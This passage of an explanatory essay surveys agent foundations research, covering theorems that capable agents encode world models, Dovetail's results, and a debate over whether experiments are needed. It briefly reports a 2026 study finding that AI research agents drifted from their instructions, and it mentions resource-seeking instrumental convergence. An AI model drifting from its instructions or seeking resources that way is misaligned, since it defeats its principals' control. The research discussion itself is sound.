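To find P, an observer gives the agent a goal with two ways to succeed. It can start with one action and then, over 100 tries of a in s, land in s′ at most k times. Or it can start with a different action and land there more than k times. If P is 0.3, an ideal agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 29 and on "at most k" from k = 30, so its very first action gives P away. For agents that aren't ideal, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

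√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth, and with n = 10,001 it is within 0.007. Therefore, if an agent can pursue long enough goals, it must encode an accurate model even if it fails often. The paper also proves that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needn't encode one.

They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error. The assumption may therefore be stronger than necessary, though an environment this small can't show how well the method would work on a large neural network.

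The theorem holds regardless of how the agent works inside, so it is very general but can't settle the agent structure problem. A large enough look-up table, with the right action for every relevant history and goal, would satisfy the assumptions, and the observer could extract a world model from it in the same way. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem doesn't locate any values either, because the goals come from outside the agent. It would get no credit under Wentworth's rules, since it is about behavior and assumes that nothing is hidden.

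It is still an advance on the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in that theorem could be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

### What Dovetail has added

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), Santiago Cifuentes, a Dovetail fellow, removed two of the 2025 theorem's assumptions. The paper allows agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. Above that, an agent could choose between the two options by tossing a coin and reveal nothing.

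The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the full state of the environment, which seems to meet one of Wentworth's requirements. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, but Cifuentes explains that this is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals refer to the hidden states and the agent can achieve one without ever knowing it has. The agent uses its knowledge of the environment only to choose its first action. After that it can move at random, because it has unlimited time. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

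Cifuentes also found a way to use much simpler goals. Landing in s′ exactly 30 times in 100 tries can happen in about 3 × 10²⁵ orders, and the original goals include all the orders for many such totals. Cifuentes asks the agent to choose between just two sequences, such as one success or four failures in a row. If P is 0.3, an ideal agent prefers three failures in a row (a chance of 0.343) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures (0.240). Together, these preferences imply that P is between 0.276 and 0.318. With these simpler goals, the theorem applies to less capable agents, and for agents that don't act at random, the error shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

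In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) asked how much a policy that is optimal for a single goal reveals about its environment. They consider an environment with n states and m actions, and an observer who initially considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. A policy without memory or randomness picks one action for each state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is, so each policy is best in an equal share of environments. Ties have probability zero. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/mⁿ of the original set, which gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information. With 3 states and 2 actions, there are 8 policies and the observer learns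 3 bits.

The result holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same in every state, whether the agent adds up its rewards over a fixed time, discounts later ones or averages them over an infinite time. It also shows that one goal requires much less information than a full description of the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy carries about 46 bits, while the full description takes 1,900 separate probabilities.

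However, a look-up table with one action for each state takes exactly n log₂ m bits to write down. The theorem implies that all of this information is about the environment, but a table is enough to hold it, and Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form a world model takes. The policy also has no memory, so it can't learn about its environment, and the information had to come from whoever selected the policy. In Altair's 2024 setup, by contrast, a single policy faces many environments and has to work out which one it is in. Harwood and colleagues want to extend the theorem to agents with memory and to policies that are only close to optimal.

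Of these results, only the one by Winter Cross, another fellow, is about structure. Altair scheduled a talk on it for February 2026 in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* treats a policy as a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states as it reads its input. Cross lets the environment keep growing, instead of limiting the length of descriptions, and measures how fast a policy's total success grows with the environment.

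A look-up table has finitely many entries, so it needs a default action for every other input. As the environment grows, almost all situations fall outside the table, and in the long run the table does no better than a policy that always takes the default action. So a policy that beats every policy that always takes one action in the long run can't be a look-up table. It must take at least two different actions, each in response to infinitely many inputs. A machine with finitely many states can do this only by going around loops, so it must contain at least two loops, one for each action.

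This is a proof that robust behavior implies something about a policy's internal structure, which is the kind of statement Altair wants. But it implies very little structure. A machine that takes one action if the last bit it read was 0 and another if it was 1 already has both loops, and nobody would call it an agent. Cross agrees that loops are a long way from agent structure, and suggests extending the proof to Turing machines, or adding assumptions about the environment until robust policies must contain something that works like a world model, a search process or a representation of values.

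## Can the theory progress without experiments?

Dovetail's theorems are all pencil-and-paper results, and Altair thinks this is the right way to work for now. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he was still "unclear on the role of experiments". He wasn't against them, but he said that if he ran one then, it would be because he felt scientists should, not because he expected it to advance his research. He was more definite by August 2025, when he wrote in *Agent foundations* that he spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems, and that he had never once thought he needed to run an experiment next.

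### Altair's argument

Powerful agents don't exist yet, and Altair believes they would be deadly by default, so nobody should build one just to study it. He also says existing AI models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand.

His other reason is that he thinks the field already has enough data. Chemists had to discover the laws behind their observations, and everyday experience couldn't tell them what matter consists of. With AI, people already know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms that developers write, but want to know what these laws will produce. For example, Altair would like to know what fraction of AI systems would undergo instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as resources. He thinks what people already know determines the answers, just as axioms and definitions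 determine whether a conjecture is true. He accepts that understanding agency takes some experience, but thinks he has enough information from decades of living among people and long conversations with other researchers.

The comparison with conjectures works only once the definitions are fixed, and Altair says in the same post that he isn't sure which mathematical objects are the right ones. Two definitions of an agent can both be consistent, and a researcher can't determine by logic alone which one fits the systems people worry about. So his argument applies better to proving theorems than to choosing definitions, which is still most of the field's work.

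People can also know the laws without knowing what they produce. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The rules are simple, but people discovered the glider, a five-cell pattern that moves across the grid, by watching the game run. Altair's argument doesn't rule out this kind of exploration. In 2023 he wondered whether running code counts as an experiment and, if so, whether a proof about Turing machines does too. A forum user called the gears to ascension suspects that experiments on smooth variants of the Game of Life could reveal something about agency, but has repeatedly tried to explain why and produced "confusing non-answers".

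### The comparison with computability theory

Altair's main precedent is computability theory, the study of what computers can and can't do. He likes it because of results like the proof that no checker can always tell whether a given program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would run forever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop if the checker predicted that it would run forever, so the checker would be wrong either way. The proof doesn't depend on transistors or any other hardware, so tests on real machines would add nothing to it.

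Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out the theory of computation if the world had depended on it, but that Archimedes couldn't have, because nothing in his life would have pointed him to the idea of a computing machine. Altair adds that people invented the first general-purpose programming languages before they built general-purpose computers, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before they built quantum computers. He thinks today's researchers have as much experience with agents as Turing had with computers.

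Altair also wrote that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two forum users doubted this. gjm thought that Turing's practical work grew out of the theory, and dsj, recalling Andrew Hodges's biography, said that Turing designed his theory to solve Hilbert's problem in pure logic. Altair replied that he wasn't very confident in his claim and was happy for someone to flag it.

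Even with this correction, the comparison partly holds, because Turing didn't need experiments. But he could judge his definition by whether it was precise enough to settle Hilbert's problem. Alonzo Church also reached an equivalent definition by a different route in 1936, which is one reason people trust both. Agent foundations has no question like Hilbert's and no comparable proof that rival definitions of an agent agree.

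Altair's other precedents are cosmologists, who can't intervene on the early universe, and nuclear physicists, who got the first chain reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try. But both groups depended on measurements. Enrico Fermi's team built about thirty smaller piles of uranium and graphite before the one that sustained a chain reaction. In 1944, Los Alamos abandoned a bomb design after measurements on plutonium from a reactor showed that it would go off too early. The physicists couldn't safely practise with full chain reactions or detonations, so they tested weaker systems that obeyed the same laws.

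### Humans and current models as tests

The critic of *Agent foundations* wants Altair to run experiments while he develops his theory. Scientists often look for things nobody has seen yet, such as a room-temperature superconductor, and the critic points out that they experiment along the way. Altair could test his ideas on humans, who are intelligent and somewhat agent-like, and on AI models, which are cheap to query. If his theory doesn't apply to either, the critic sees no reason to trust that it will apply to the first artificial general intelligence, which Soares expects to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess".

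Altair answered that by "experiments" he didn't mean every kind of contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic, and he plans to work out concrete applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. He doesn't have one yet, so "there's not really anything to check".

This is a fair answer about testing a finished theory, but experiments can also help researchers work out what to prove. For example, Richens and colleagues tested trained agents, and the results suggested that their theorem might hold under weaker assumptions. Altair also counts his experience of people as evidence about agents, so he can't easily say that humans are too unlike the agents he wants to understand.

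Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory. String theorists study scales that no experiment can reach, and in Showell's view agent foundations researchers do much the same when they study idealized superintelligent systems. Early computer scientists could at least expect to run experiments later. Altair replied that he doesn't study idealized superintelligent systems. He wants a theory of agency in general, one "that can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems". Showell asked to see such predictions and said that the field works by studying idealized systems, whatever its goal. Altair denied that most of the field works that way, but didn't offer a prediction.

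Altair's reply is hard to reconcile with his claim that current models don't display the phenomenon. If a theory of agency makes testable predictions about these models, they must display enough of the phenomenon to test it. Perhaps he means only that experiments are useless until there is a theory to test. That is defensible, but it would make the missing theory the obstacle rather than anything about the models.

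Cole Wyeth, another researcher, replied to Showell with a prediction from a related theory about learning. Ray Solomonoff's universal distribution gives a sequence a higher probability if short programs can generate it, and each extra bit halves a program's weight. Wyeth predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting this distribution without further training, and reported that they apparently are. Wyeth calls the connection very loose, and the example concerns prediction rather than agency, but it shows very abstract theory leading to a test on existing models.

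The claim about current models has also become harder to defend since August 2025. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, found that AI agents could do the engineering of a research project but were bad at backing out of dead ends, had little sense of their resources, and drifted from their instructions. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways.

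These systems pursue a goal over many steps, but they fail in ways that a theory of agents should be able to describe. Backing out of a dead end takes planning, and drifting from instructions depends at least partly on how a system represents its goal. These systems look like the messy agents that Altair wants his theory to cover. They may lack whatever would make a far more powerful agent dangerous, so a theory's success on them wouldn't prove that it holds for such an agent. But a definition of agent structure that had absurd implications for these systems would be a poor candidate.

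### Whether intelligence is too complex for a neat theory

The commenter under the 2023 agenda who thinks there are many ways to model any intelligent system also doubts that there is a crisp way to classify such systems. Language models already count as optimizers in several ways at once, since optimization happens in training, in fine-tuning and within a single conversation, and the commenter thinks little of use follows from this. The commenter also expects an AI built strictly according to a clean theory to be too simple to cope with the real world. Altair's plan doesn't require building such an AI, but it does require his measure of agent structure to give roughly the same result however a researcher models the system.

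Mateusz Bagiński, who found Altair's post partly persuasive, thinks it is an open question whether a theory of agents will look like computability theory or like the study of complex systems, where people can prove some neat things but often have to observe and simulate as well. His example is Kleiber's law, which says that an animal's energy use grows with the ¾ power of its mass, so that an animal 10,000 times heavier uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists found this pattern by measuring animals. Decades later, Geoffrey West and colleagues explained it by deriving it from the properties of the networks that carry resources around the body.

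Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised similar doubts in his 2018 post "Realism about rationality", which criticized the assumption that there is a simple, powerful theory of intelligence. A commenter called Villiam defended the assumption with a story about two groups trying to understand the planets. One group insists that planets move in circles, and the other insists that no simple rule will ever fit. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors find the answer. Ngo replied that planetary motion is unusually easy to formalize. He argued that if the question were what makes people happy or startups succeed, the first group might spend years on elegant equations with unjustified simplifications, while the second learned by trying things.

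The real history of planetary astronomy partly supports both sides. Johannes Kepler kept looking for a simple rule because he believed the laws were simple, and he found one. But he gave up on circles because his best model of Mars disagreed with Tycho Brahe's very accurate observations by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon.

Ngo has since written, in a comment on Altair's post, that he now endorses something very close to the view he had criticized, and that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He also agreed with a comment by Kaarel, who expects a broad field that includes Turing's work on computation, Darwin's on evolution and Chomsky's on syntax, and doesn't expect one final theory of agents. Ngo's change of mind is some evidence for Altair's view, because Ngo knew the objections well. But it is weak evidence, because he doesn't explain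 in his comment what convinced him.

### Slow feedback and Dovetail's record

A commenter on Altair's agenda asked how anyone would know whether he was making real progress. Another replied that pressure for quick feedback pushes researchers toward easy problems. Einstein, for example, was already puzzled by light at 16 but had nothing publishable on it for about ten years. The first commenter agreed that this was a danger but thought researchers should at least try to get feedback faster, and guessed that Altair was already doing what made sense.

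A promising research program and a hopeless one can look the same for a long time. Suppose, for illustration, that a promising program has a 30% chance of a notable result in its first three years and a hopeless one has a 5% chance. Someone who starts at even odds and sees no result should still give the program a 42% chance of being promising. Three years without a result are therefore weak evidence of failure, so a researcher can spend that long on a hopeless program and barely notice.

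Altair has set milestones by which others can judge his progress. He began at the start of 2022, and in 2023 he said he should have something he could write up as a paper by the end of his third year. By the end of his sixth, he hoped to have a substantial body of results, even if they were negative.

He missed the first of these targets. In March 2025 he reported on a fellowship he had run with a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. By mid-February he had paid four fellows a total of about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of work. They had written four explanatory posts, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers, because he didn't think they had results worth publishing. He also wrote, "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result." He attributed this partly to the field and partly to his own skill, since he could think of researchers who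 had produced similar work in three months. Much of the fellowship also went to bringing people up to speed, and he couldn't keep up with four separate projects.

People outside the field had raised doubts about its tractability long before this. Daniel Dewey, for example, questioned MIRI's research program in 2017. By 2024, MIRI had become too pessimistic to keep sponsoring its agent foundations team.

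Dovetail's record looks better at the end of 2026. Altair's first theorem paper, written with Harwood and colleagues, appeared in February, a little over a year after the deadline he had set himself, and they revised it in July. Cifuentes also published his theorem in February. Both papers received funding from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Dovetail, under Harwood's name, among 15 projects with budgets of up to £500,000, though ARIA said in its *‘Mathematics for Safe AI’ funding call* that it expected most awards to be smaller.

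Other researchers have started to cite the work. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), a paper about the internal features that robust decision-making selects for, cites Harwood and colleagues. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), about language models that serve as world models for agents, cites Cifuentes. A citation shows that people outside Dovetail know about a theorem, but not that the theorem has changed how anyone builds or tests a system.

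The group's interests are also a little broader than Altair's argument suggests. One fellow who joined in winter 2025 was asking what it would take to test the natural abstractions hypothesis, and whether existing language models fit it. The hypothesis is that very different minds end up with the same basic concepts.

The new theorems have helped less with the problem Altair considers central. They use standard definitions of environments, goals and policies, and leave open what makes a policy an agent. In *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations*, from November 2025, Altair was still comparing ways to describe "stuff happening over time". He needs such a description because optimization, observation and computation all happen over time.

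### What AI mathematicians could change

AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which would transform agent foundations if the field lacked only proofs. But Altair's agent structure problem also lacks a precise statement to prove, and will until someone can define how much agent structure a policy has.

In March 2026 a forum user asked *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. One theorist replied that a colleague tried to use a language model for something at least once a day on average. The theorist said the models were best at finding known facts, could write useful code, and occasionally completed a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple, but were "almost always useless" for anything novel. When someone later asked about the newer models Fable and Sol, the reply was that they were better at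 what earlier models could already do, and that it was too early to judge the rest.

By October 2026, at least one researcher in a nearby area was relying on AI for more than searches. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), from a project that Ngo mentored, studies people who end up in bad situations because of how their present and future selves play against each other. It introduces new kinds of equilibrium by varying a standard test of whether a player could gain by changing a single move. Its author developed the mathematics "with substantial AI assistance". This is at least close to what Altair needs, since it involves trying out new definitions as well as proving things about old ones.

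Dovetail has many questions that are ready for a prover, including the extensions that Harwood and colleagues want for their theorem. In 2025 Altair tried to hire contractors to write computer-checkable versions of two older theorems about controllers and models, but gave up because it would have cost too much. AI could make this work much cheaper.

Proofs that take little effort to produce could also help Altair test his definitions. If he proposed a formula for agent structure, he could ask an AI to find a look-up table that scores close to 1 or an obvious planner that scores close to 0. If it found either, he could discard the formula the same day instead of possibly spending months building on it, and he wouldn't need to run experiments on a real model.

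Someone would still have to propose the formula and decide which counterexamples matter. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found agents weak at this kind of judgment in July 2026 because they responded uncreatively to flaws in a research design, though they may improve. A formula could also pass every mathematical check and still not describe the agents that companies are building. Altair could find this out only by applying the formula to those agents.
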